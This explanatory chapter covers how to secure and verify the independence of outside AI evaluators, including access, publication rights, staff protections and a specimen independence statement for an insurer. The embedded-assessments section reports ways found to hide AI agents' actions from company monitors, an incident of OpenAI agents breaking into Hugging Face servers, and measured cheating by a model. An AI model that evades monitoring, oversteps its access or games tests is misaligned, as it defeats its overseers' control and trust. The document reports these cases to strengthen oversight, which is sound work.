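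It is also useful for an evaluator to ask for the developer's own test results. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an attestation reveals no secrets and takes the developer little effort, but the evaluator has to take it on trust. Full reports would let the evaluator check the developer's methods as well as its conclusions, but would also expose more sensitive material.

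### Time

The Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the most capable models. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, received one week. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four, according to NPR. It narrowed its assessment and publicly reported the shortfall. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also evaluates models, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a test.

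Evaluators with little time tend to run the tests they already have. They can find obvious faults but seldom have time to design new tests, fix broken ones or repeat a surprising result. If the vendor's trial account handled 200 claims a day, the insurer's laboratory would need five days to run all 1,000 claims once. A five-day window would leave no time to find out why the candidate had failed on storm damage.

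Longer access requires more supervision by the developer's staff and can delay a release. If the developer keeps improving its model during those 20 days, it may also release something different from what the evaluator tested. The insurer can avoid this by having the vendor freeze the candidate for the full test, or by allowing changes and paying for a shorter retest of the final version.

Release dates put pressure on everyone involved, so a rushed evaluation is not by itself evidence of capture. The greater danger is that an evaluator accepts too little time because it fears the company will otherwise choose someone else. SecureBio's disclosure at least lets readers give the result less weight.

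### Embedded assessments

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded assessments, which let evaluators examine live systems, read internal documents and question staff, usually in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to run them.

The case for these protections relies on a handful of trials. In March 2026 one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. The researcher found that changing one setting made an agent's traffic look as if it came from a different source, which hid it from the monitors. METR judged that the flaw would have been very hard to see without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. It also reported a bug that left some agents' work unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day.

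That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

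These trials are good evidence that people on site can find faults that outsiders would miss. They do not show how many faults remained, because few evaluators took part and they looked at a narrow range of systems for short periods.

Evaluators can learn about unwritten practices by interviewing staff and attending meetings, but employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move delicate conversations elsewhere. The developer has to vet and supervise its visitors and issue them with computers. The evaluators have to give up other work, and few organisations are qualified to replace them. Evaluators on site may also overhear trade secrets unrelated to their task.

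Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as the developer's own risk assessors, and that the developer grant further requests unless it can give a specific reason to refuse. This leaves the developer in control of its systems but lets the evaluator report a refusal. Delays also matter. When METR and Redwood investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they planned two days on site and needed six, spread over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* recounts that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They were never able to query the model involved.

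The timing of visits also affects what evaluators see. A developer that chooses when they visit may invite them when it expects good results, and a fixed schedule gives it time to tidy its records. Surprise visits avoid both problems but are hard to arrange when every visitor needs vetting and an escort. Charnock and colleagues prefer a permanent presence, like that of the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. They also suggest that off-site colleagues review the evaluators' findings from time to time, since evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff may grow too sympathetic.

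An insurer is unlikely to need someone stationed at its vendor's offices. It might get much of the same benefit from a few private interviews with the engineers who built the candidate and a look at the record of past failures.

### Confidentiality and control of the report

Most evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement before they see an unreleased model. The agreement protects trade secrets and makes developers more willing to share them. It weakens the evaluator only if the developer can use it to control the findings. The contract therefore has to distinguish between the rights a developer may claim over a draft report.

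Fact-checking lets the developer point out errors while the evaluator decides what to change. It takes a little time and usually improves the report. Redaction lets the developer remove certain kinds of detail, such as instructions for exploiting a flaw it has not yet fixed. A right of approval gives the developer much more control, because the evaluator cannot publish without its consent. Readers of an approved report cannot know what the developer would have refused to approve, or how many other reports it has blocked.

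In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's public summary of its tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR had received sensitive information. The summary still reports that METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The approval requirement didn't suppress that finding, but nobody outside the two organisations can check whether it affected other findings.

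Some contracts could include an exit clause that lets the developer withdraw before publication, in which case the public learns only the purpose and dates of the evaluation. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it also lets the company hide an unfavourable result. Charnock and colleagues conclude that evaluators need a guarantee that developers cannot block their findings.

### The argument over publication

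When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, he said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

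Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

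A week later Anthropic announced its terms with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that outsiders with deep access can instead publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received equipment, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover.

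These terms are much better than a right of approval, but not every evaluator gets them. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluator. Those in the first need its approval to publish, and those in the second do not. METR is in the third, which has similar publication rights to the second and more access. SecureBio started in the first tier, and Anthropic said it would consider giving it more access and wider publication rights after its current review. There are fair reasons to start a new evaluator on a small task, but the company under review decides who moves up, which gives first-tier evaluators a reason to please it. This incentive would be weaker if the company published its criteria for promotion and someone else applied them.

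The details a company redacts as trade secrets may be the ones that show how risky a model is. Amodei proposed that companies could redact security-sensitive, privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" is the loosest of these categories, since almost any serious fault could reduce a company's sales. Charnock and colleagues would have evaluators state whether the redactions matter to their conclusions, which takes little effort and reveals no secrets.

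In the OpenAI monitoring pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators, METR and Redwood, could not independently disclose redactions, according to The Straits Times. They said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

METR and Redwood's separate report on the Hugging Face break-in reveals more about the evaluators themselves. They said they had changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI but, apart from the redactions, had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. The prospect of future access affected what they wrote without anyone having to threaten them. They deserve credit for admitting this,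 since a less candid evaluator would leave readers unaware of the same pressure.

The insurer can avoid part of this problem because it is the main reader of its laboratory's report. It can require a complete confidential copy and let the vendor redact only the version that goes to outsiders.

### Legal protection, rotation and cooling-off periods

An evaluator may fear being sued for breaking into a system to test it or for publishing an embarrassing result. A contract can include a safe harbour, the company's promise not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. The main difficulty is negotiating that scope. If the terms are too narrow, the evaluator may stop when it finds something unexpected, but loose terms could protect real misuse.

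AI developers may also withhold documents from evaluators for fear that a court will order their disclosure. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators agree to warn the developer of any such demand where the law allows, and to seek confidential treatment for sensitive material. The agreement should also preserve whistleblowing rights, so that a confidentiality clause does not stop an evaluator from reporting serious danger to the authorities.

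Rotating evaluators between reviews limits how familiar they become with the company, but each new team has to learn the company's systems from the beginning, and another team must be available to hire. If the insurer cannot find a second laboratory that understands claims, it could keep the first and have one outsider reread the lab's findings.

Cooling-off periods restrict where evaluators may work next. Some senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have examined. The rule gives them less reason to be lenient in the hope of a job. AI companies also want evaluators to wait before joining a competitor, but that restriction protects the company's secrets rather than the evaluator's judgement. Being bound by both restrictions may leave few employers to choose from, which makes evaluators harder to recruit.

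These rules cannot remove every personal tie. According to NPR, METR disclosed in one report that it shared a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees. The field is so small that a ban on all past connections would exclude too many qualified people, so evaluators have to declare and manage their ties.

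### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on the company's employees, who may risk more by speaking. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

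OpenAI said in a statement on 9 October that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what they had disclosed, and said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It also said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement.

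The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave a reason only verbally, which was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes the real cause was months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni reported being told they had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.

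The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI began looking for a source after the news site The Information published details of a new OpenAI model's design in September. Balesni said that investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whom METR had contracted to help analyse the Hugging Face logs, and asked to see the employees' messages to him on Signal. Some of the three had set messages to disappear. OpenAI said that it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Wang, however, was told that the reason was repeated access to an executive's email, and says that the one sensitive message was opened by mistake and reported at once. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt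 denies leaking any to The Information.

The public evidence does not show why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. OpenAI has not published its investigation, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own account. The effect on other employees may not depend on who is right. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, though this is second-hand testimony from one side of the dispute. Korbak also asked for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which is a sensible request whichever side is right.

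Anthropic's arrangement with METR includes such a rule, which told employees to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model design. METR had also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. The insurer's contract could name the vendor's engineers who may speak to the laboratory, the channels they may use and the subjects they must avoid. An engineer who knows that the candidate mishandles storm claims could then say so without guessing whether it is allowed.

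### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the well-documented certification of Boeing's 737 MAX, the manufacturer's own employees helped judge the successor to an aircraft already in use. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the MAX as a change to the existing 737 design. American law allows the FAA to delegate part of its checking to a manufacturer's employees, who act for the agency while the company pays their salaries. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software known as MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading.

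In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, reported that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to independently assess how Boeing proposed to certify it. The panel also wanted regulators to examine how each change affects the whole aircraft. In February 2021 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing's delegation structure did not ensure that the employees acting for the FAA were independent enough.

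Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, while certification was under way. Of those who responded, 39 per cent perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The House of Representatives' transportation committee published these figures in its final report of September 2020. It also found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, including the results of a simulator test in which a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly.

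The survey records the pressure respondents perceived but does not connect it to any particular decision about MCAS, so it does not prove that pressure caused the crashes. The accidents had several causes, and nobody can rerun the certification with independent engineers for comparison. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation defended delegation and concluded that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. Boeing also kept information from the FAA, so outside evaluators with the same limited information might have missed the danger too.

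For a qualification, the case is strongest as a warning against combining the two weaknesses. If the insurer lets the vendor's staff run some of the tests because they know the candidate best, it needs its own access to the raw results, and those staff need a way to report pressure to someone other than their manager.

### Signs a reader can check

Readers outside the negotiations can still learn a good deal from the published report. Unexplained redactions are a bad sign. A trustworthy report includes who removed material, the kind of reason they had, and the evaluator's view on whether the omissions affect the conclusions. A report without visible gaps may also be missing material, as the OpenAI pilot shows, so a description of the publication terms is useful too. If the company had a right of approval, the absence of bad news is weaker evidence that the evaluator found none.

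The dates of access show whether the evaluator had enough time. Four days may be enough to run a fixed set of questions but far too little to search for hidden faults. If the report does not list the tests the evaluator planned but dropped, the insurer can ask the laboratory for a list.

The last check is whether the evaluator tested what the company released. A report should identify the version, the date, the settings and the safeguards that were switched on. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR listed both the final version and a "railfree" one. Tests without guardrails can show what a model is capable of, but customers will use it with the guardrails on. The review of OpenAI's monitoring covered the system as of 21 July 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI was already expanding that system during the review. If the insurer's vendor updates the candidate after the test, the new version has not yet passed, because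 the laboratory's 912 correct claims came from the old one.

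## Writing and checking an independence statement

An independence statement is a signed declaration of the evaluator's ties, funding, access and control over its findings, made for one qualification. A test report can include which version the evaluator tested and how long it had, but seldom includes who paid the evaluator last year or which analyst is hoping for a job with the vendor, so the statement records those facts.

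An independence statement tells the insurer's audit committee about ties it may not know of, such as an analyst at the laboratory who used to work for the vendor. Once the laboratory has signed a promise to report any job offer from the vendor, its analysts also can't treat an offer as a private matter. If the statement is specific, other people can check it. An accountant can compare "the vendor paid us $45,000 in 2025" with the laboratory's books, while "we are independent" is too vague to disprove.

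Disclosing a tie does not remove it, so the insurer should first remove the ties it can by choosing another laboratory or analyst, then use the statement to address the rest.

### The rule for financial auditors

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress set up to oversee the audits of public companies, has required declarations of this kind since 2008 under Rule 3526, in its *Section 3. Auditing and Related Professional Practice Standards*. Before it is hired, an audit firm must describe in writing to the company's audit committee all relationships with the company, or with the people who oversee its financial reporting, that "may reasonably be thought to bear on independence". The firm must then discuss the possible effects with the committee and keep a record of the discussion. Once hired, it must repeat these steps at least once a year and each time affirm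 in writing that it is independent.

This wording, like the IESBA Code's reasonable third party test, doesn't depend on the auditor's own opinion. It also covers ties that nobody thought to list.

Rule 3526 applies alongside outright bans. Under Rule 3521, an auditor is not independent if it receives a contingent fee from the client, meaning a fee whose payment or amount depends on the finding. The ban also covers indirect payments, and disclosing the fee does not exempt the auditor.

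Even so, signed affirmations have sometimes been wrong. WilmerHale's *PCAOB Offers Guidance on Communications to Audit Committees Related to Independence* (2019) explains that the PCAOB issued guidance after its inspectors found deficiencies and audit firms asked for help. The guidance covered auditors that had broken an independence rule but believed they could continue the audit. Such a firm has to summarise each violation for the audit committee, and the firm and the committee each decide whether the audit can continue. If auditors make these mistakes despite having a regulator and regular inspections, a buyer should not take an AI evaluator's signature on trust.

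### AEF-1 and SecureBio's practices

The closest equivalent for AI evaluation is AEF-1, a standard and checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. The Forum is a network of outside evaluators that the research nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The evaluators therefore wrote their own independence standard. They know the work best, but they also have to meet the requirements they set.

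SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, has published how it applies the standard. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, and it discloses which in its public reports. It accepts no funding that depends on results, chooses its own methods and controls its own analysis. Developers see a draft and can point out confidential business information, but have no authority to redact an unfavourable result. SecureBio also discloses which versions of a model it could use and for how long, and whether any shortfall in access is likely to have affected its judgement.

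These are general practices, and individual contracts can differ. SecureBio's page appears to have been written before SecureBio entered Anthropic's first tier, where evaluators need approval to publish. Because a reader of a particular report needs to know whether a right of approval applied to it, the insurer should ask for a statement about its own qualification and not accept a link to a policy.

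AEF-1 also has a recusal rule. Kalkar and colleagues report that evaluators should take no part in an evaluation if they or an immediate family member hold direct equity in the company being evaluated. In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* set further conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under these conditions, no frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant commercial business with it, and no reward should depend on the findings.

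In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. An evaluator must disclose ownership by a competitor, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it. An evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, then starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father has also invested in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

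The example is invented and doesn't show that any real evaluator has slanted a finding, but it's a useful test for a draft statement. Much depends on how the statement defines family. The PCAOB's definition of an "immediate family member" covers a spouse or equivalent and dependents, so it would leave out the sister. Listing the covered relatives avoids this problem. The point about competitors also matters to the insurer, because a laboratory that belongs to the incumbent's supplier has a reason to fail the candidate.

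### Should a statement cover beliefs?

Bak-Coleman's other complaint is harder to turn into a form. Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces links between the Forum's twelve members, their donors and the AI industry. For example, the head of one organisation once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Many of the groups grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on risks from advanced AI.

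Kalkar and colleagues share part of this concern. They cite other researchers' finding that evaluators and AI company staff often hold similar views about the risks, which may weaken scrutiny even if nobody intends it. They allow evaluators to hold views as long as those views don't settle the findings in advance, and they concede that nobody has a good way to measure ideological conflicts.

An independence statement can list an evaluator's donors, past employers and board seats, which are matters of record, and let readers draw their own conclusions. A declaration of beliefs would be impossible to verify, and asking for one might penalise people who answer candidly. Where a shared outlook is a serious worry, hiring a second evaluator with different funders will help more than adding a paragraph to the statement.

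### Audit Cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader record to accompany an evaluation report. The card's six parts cover who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work. Integrity here means how the auditors were selected, who paid them and what incentives they had.

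Twenty reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025 were scored on how much of this they already included. Each part received 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. Integrity had the lowest average score, 0.15. Only three reports gave any detail on selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and these details tended to concern people hired to provide a human comparison, not the main evaluators. Seven reports described the auditors' access or resources. None listed the changes that would make its findings obsolete.

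Official guidance was little better. Of 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and company policies, eight called for details of integrity and two for details of access. The scores measure what people reported, not how well they tested. Most of the reports came from developers, who may have seen no need to explain who had selected them. All the reports predate AEF-1. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* introduces a workshop that the EU's AI Office has since held on independence requirements for outside evaluators of the most capable models.

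The table compares these models with the fields that a qualification needs.

| Field | PCAOB rules | AEF-1 and SecureBio's practices | Audit Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | All relationships that may reasonably bear on independence | SecureBio discloses funding, or the lack of it, in each public report | Funding sources |
| Pay that depends on the result | Banned | SecureBio refuses it | Incentive structure |
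| Equity and employment | Part of the general duty to describe relationships | AEF-1 excludes holders of direct equity; SecureBio discloses other conflicts | Auditors' background, anonymised if necessary |
| Choice of methods | Outside Rule 3526 | SecureBio chooses | Methods, with reasons |
| Access and time | Outside Rule 3526 | Model versions, access period and effect of any shortfall | Access, computing power, time and money |
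| Control of findings | Outside Rule 3526 | Developers can protect secrets but not hide poor results | Contract terms and review of the work |
| AI judges | None | No separate field, though SecureBio discloses tools and settings | No separate field |
| Updates | Written affirmation at least once a year | SecureBio publishes corrections and dated changes to its practices | Conditions that make findings obsolete |

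Rule 3526 has the best procedure because the client reads the declaration before hiring the auditor. SecureBio and Audit Cards have better fields for AI because they cover who controlled the evaluator's access to the system, which a financial auditor rarely has to explain. The insurer can use Rule 3526's procedure with these fields.

### What to put in each field, and how to check it

**Funding.** The laboratory should state who pays for the evaluation, how much, and whether any part depends on the verdict. It should also list all income from the vendor, the incumbent's supplier and the insurer over the past three years, and the share of its total income this represents, since a $45,000 payment that means little to a large firm may keep a small one in business. Free computing power and model access should be listed too. The statement should explain any bonus for accuracy, like the one in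 Gujarat, even though it does not depend on whether the candidate passes. To check this information, the insurer can read the contract, inspect invoices, and ask the vendor for its own list of payments. The insurer can then ask about any discrepancies, but both parties might leave out the same payment, so the insurer's contract should include a right to inspect the laboratory's accounts.

**Equity and employment.** Each evaluator should declare shares, options, past jobs and consulting, along with any offers or talks about future work. Public company registers can reveal directors and large shareholders, but seldom a few thousand dollars of listed shares or an employee's options, so the laboratory needs its own register of interests. Entries dated before the contract are more convincing than a form everyone filled in the day before signing the statement. The vendor can confirm who worked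 for it and when. No record can show what job someone hopes for, so the best available substitute is a promise to report any job approach within days. Evaluators have a fair claim to privacy, so the audit committee could see the names while outside readers see only the number and type of ties.

The **choice of methods** field should name who wrote the acceptance rule, who drew the 1,000 claims and who wrote the scoring code. Emails, file histories and dated drafts will show whether the vendor suggested a test that the laboratory adopted unchanged.

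**Access and time.** The laboratory should list the exact version of the system it tested, the kind of access it had, the dates, and anything it asked for and did not get. The vendor's server logs and the laboratory's own records should agree on the version, access and dates. Refused requests are recorded in the correspondence.

**Control of findings.** A copy of the relevant contract clause is better than a description of it. The statement should include any right to block publication, even if nobody has ever used it. METR set a useful example by rejecting the flattering label "audit" for its early work on GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that the label didn't fit, partly because confidentiality agreements gave METR no right to disclose its findings to outsiders.

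The statement should name the developer, model family and version of the candidate, the incumbent and every AI judge. Billing records and logs will confirm which judge the laboratory used. The candidate's origins are harder to establish, since a vendor may have built its product on another company's model, and the laboratory often has only the vendor's word. When it does, the statement should attribute the claim to the vendor.

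For each recusal, the laboratory should name the person, describe the tie and state what the person may not do. File permissions and sign-off records can show whether a recused analyst opened the results. Recusal works poorly for the laboratory's director, who decides everyone else's pay and promotion and so can influence their work without handling any claims. An insurer therefore needs another laboratory if the director has the tie.

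Renewing an independence statement yearly is too infrequent for an evaluation that lasts a month. The laboratory should sign the statement before it receives the candidate and again when it delivers the verdict, and report any changes in between. The statement should also carry an end date and list events that void it, such as a new version of the candidate or a concealed tie. If the laboratory omits a tie by honest mistake and promptly corrects the statement, the verdict should be reviewed again only if that tie might have affected it.

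### A specimen for the insurer

In this specimen, the laboratory has done business with the vendor before and employs one of its former engineers.

> **Independence statement: claims model, candidate version 4.2**
>
> The insurer's audit committee hired us and pays us $60,000, whatever the verdict. In 2025 the vendor paid us $45,000 for other work, 6 per cent of our income. We have had no other money, credits or promises of work from the vendor or the incumbent's supplier since 2023.
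>
> No evaluator, and no partner, parent, child or sibling of an evaluator, holds shares or options in either company. R. Osei worked for the vendor until March 2025 and takes no part. Nobody else has worked for either company since 2021 or discussed a job with it.
>
> The insurer wrote the acceptance rule and drew the 1,000 claims. We chose all other methods. The vendor gives us black-box access to the frozen version for 20 business days.
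>
> An AI judge from model family A scores the candidate's written reasons. The vendor states that the candidate belongs to family B.
>
> The vendor may correct facts and redact trade secrets from the public version. It cannot change or block findings.
>
> We will report changes within two working days. A concealed tie or a new candidate version voids this statement, which ends on 30 June 2027.
>
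> *Signed by the director and every evaluator, 7 January 2027*

The same laboratory could sign the following version without writing anything false.

> We are an independent laboratory with no material conflicts of interest. The vendor did not pay for this evaluation. No evaluator currently works for the vendor or directly holds its shares. We applied industry-standard methods with the help of a leading AI model and had sufficient access to the candidate. The vendor reviewed our report only for accuracy and confidentiality. We manage potential conflicts under our internal policy.

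| Phrase | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| "no material conflicts" | Any tie that the laboratory itself considers unimportant |
| "did not pay for this evaluation" | The $45,000 for other work, or the promise of a later contract |
| "currently works for" | A job that ended last month, or one that starts next month |
| "directly holds" | Options, a stake through a fund, or a husband's shares |
| "the vendor" | Every tie to the incumbent's supplier |
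| "industry-standard methods" | A test that the vendor proposed |
| "a leading AI model" | A judge from the candidate's own family |
| "sufficient access" | Four days with an older version |
| "accuracy and confidentiality" | A right to hold back the report until the laboratory removes whatever the vendor calls confidential |
| "under our internal policy" | Whether Osei stood aside |

Most of these phrases limit a denial to a certain period, a narrow scope or one company. A reader can find them by assuming the writer chose every word carefully and asking what each denial leaves out. Missing numbers, names and dates are another warning sign. The weak version has none, so an accountant has nothing to check against records.

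A long statement can hide ties as well. If the laboratory lists forty conference lunches, the committee may skim past the $45,000 in the middle. Listing the largest ties first, with amounts, makes them harder to hide.

### Experiments on disclosure

People who disclose a conflict may behave worse afterwards. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) with students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some of the students, the estimators, had to guess the value of coins in a series of jars that they saw briefly and from a distance. Others, the advisers, could examine the jars more closely and sent the estimators a suggested value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. The advisers' pay differed between three groups:

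- In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. They suggested about $16.50 on average.
- In another, advisers earned more when the guess was high, and the estimators did not know this. The average suggestion was about $20.
- In the last group, advisers also earned more for high guesses, but the estimators knew. The average suggestion rose to about $24.

Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough. Their average guess was about $18, compared with about $17 when they didn't know about the conflict and $14 when the advisers had none. With disclosure, estimators earned less and advisers earned more.

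The experimenters offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect recipients to discount their advice, and they may feel that a fair warning gives them moral licence to mislead. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers reported four more studies that supported both explanations and again found that recipients discounted too little. Recipients did better when they could compare the biased advice directly with unbiased advice.

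Other experiments show that this result depends on the setting. The advisers in the coin experiment could not refuse their conflict, had no reputation to protect and faced no penalty. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein ran three experiments with real money at stake and found that when advisers could refuse a conflict, the prospect of disclosure, whether compulsory or voluntary, led more of them to refuse it so that they could disclose that they had none. Church and Kuang, in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009), found that disclosure reduced bias when people could pay to have a misleading adviser punished. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could also reduce bias where it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first.

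A trial at a medical journal suggests that experts read disclosures no better than students do. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) randomly gave some of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*'s reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures along with the manuscripts. The reviewers rated the papers' quality at about 2.7 out of 5 whether or not they had seen the disclosures. Some of the papers may have deserved no lower mark, so the trial doesn't prove that the reviewers were wrong, but it does show that giving an expert a disclosure may change nothing.

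None of these experiments involved AI evaluators, and a laboratory with a reputation to protect is in a very different position from an anonymous student in the coin experiment. The evidence is still good enough to guide the timing of a statement. If the insurer asks for it before signing the contract, the laboratory can drop a conflict or lose the job, as in the 2014 experiments. If the statement first appears as an appendix to the verdict, the situation is close to the coin experiment, because the laboratory has already done the work, the committee has no alternative to compare it with, and everyone may feel that disclosure has dealt with the problem.

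The committee should also decide in advance how to respond to each kind of tie, rather than rely on mentally discounting a conflicted report, which people do badly. For instance, shares in the vendor could require recusal, and recent income from the vendor could require a second laboratory to repeat part of the test.

### Who should read it, and what gives it force

The main reader of the independence statement should be the insurer's audit committee, which can refuse the evaluator and does not need the candidate to pass. The committee should discuss the statement without the laboratory in the room. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people who heard an adviser disclose a conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly to avoid seeming suspicious of the adviser. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict,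 or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

The vendor and the incumbent's supplier should see the statement too, with private details removed. Each knows things about the laboratory that the insurer doesn't, and each has a motive to expose ties that favour the other. They also have a motive to invent objections, so the committee should act only on objections supported by documents.

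The insurer will have to create its own consequence for a false statement. Kalkar and colleagues want an oversight body to review evaluators' work, choosing some cases at random and others because of high stakes or credible complaints. The body could order more testing at the evaluator's expense, pause new assignments and finally revoke the evaluator's designation. Until such a body exists, the insurer's contract can require a laboratory that conceals a tie to return its fee and pay for a new evaluation. Individual signatures also help. PCAOB Rule 3502 forbids people at an audit firm from knowingly or recklessly contributing to certain violations by the firm, which makes it harder for them to blame the institution.

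The penalty should be for concealing a tie, because a laboratory that loses the work whenever it admits one will learn to word its statements like the weak version. If the penalty is too heavy, laboratories may refuse to sign or overwhelm the committee with trivial disclosures. A short period for correcting honest omissions reduces both risks.

The vendor also knows whom it has paid or offered jobs, so the insurer can require it to countersign those parts of the statement and to agree that its candidate will be rejected if it has hidden a payment. The vendor has more to fear from a false signature than the laboratory does, because it might lose the sale, whereas the laboratory might lose a $60,000 fee.

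## Fixing the acceptance rule before the candidate is tested

An evaluator with no ties to declare can still reach the verdict an interested party wants if that party has already changed the acceptance rule in its favor. Someone at the insurer might widen the margin after a weak pilot, drop a test the candidate would fail, or give extra weight to the test it does best on. They might also compare the candidate with an outdated version of the incumbent, or let the vendor keep trying until a version passes. Every score in the report would still be accurate, and a back-check would confirm it.

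The main protection is to fix the rule before anyone sees the candidate's results, when nobody can yet tell which change would help it.

### Non-inferiority and the CARE criteria

To accept a cheaper model, the insurer needs good evidence that the model is not worse than the incumbent by more than the margin. Statisticians call a test for this a non-inferiority test.

The insurer's earlier rule, which required the candidate to sort at least 910 of 1,000 claims correctly, was a rough version. It treats the score on one sample as the candidate's true accuracy, so a candidate that sorts exactly 91 per cent of all claims correctly would pass about half the time, depending on which claims the insurer drew. A non-inferiority test allows for that luck. The evaluator calculates the largest loss of quality plausible given the sample, and passes the candidate only if that loss is within the margin.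 By the usual convention, a candidate exactly at the margin should pass only 5 per cent of the time.

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, set out criteria for replacing one AI model with another in live use. They work on customer service for the food-delivery company Meituan, where they developed a mid-sized in-house model to take over from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The new model qualifies as a replacement if it meets three conditions:

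- Its quality is no more than a stated tolerance below the incumbent's: Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − δ.
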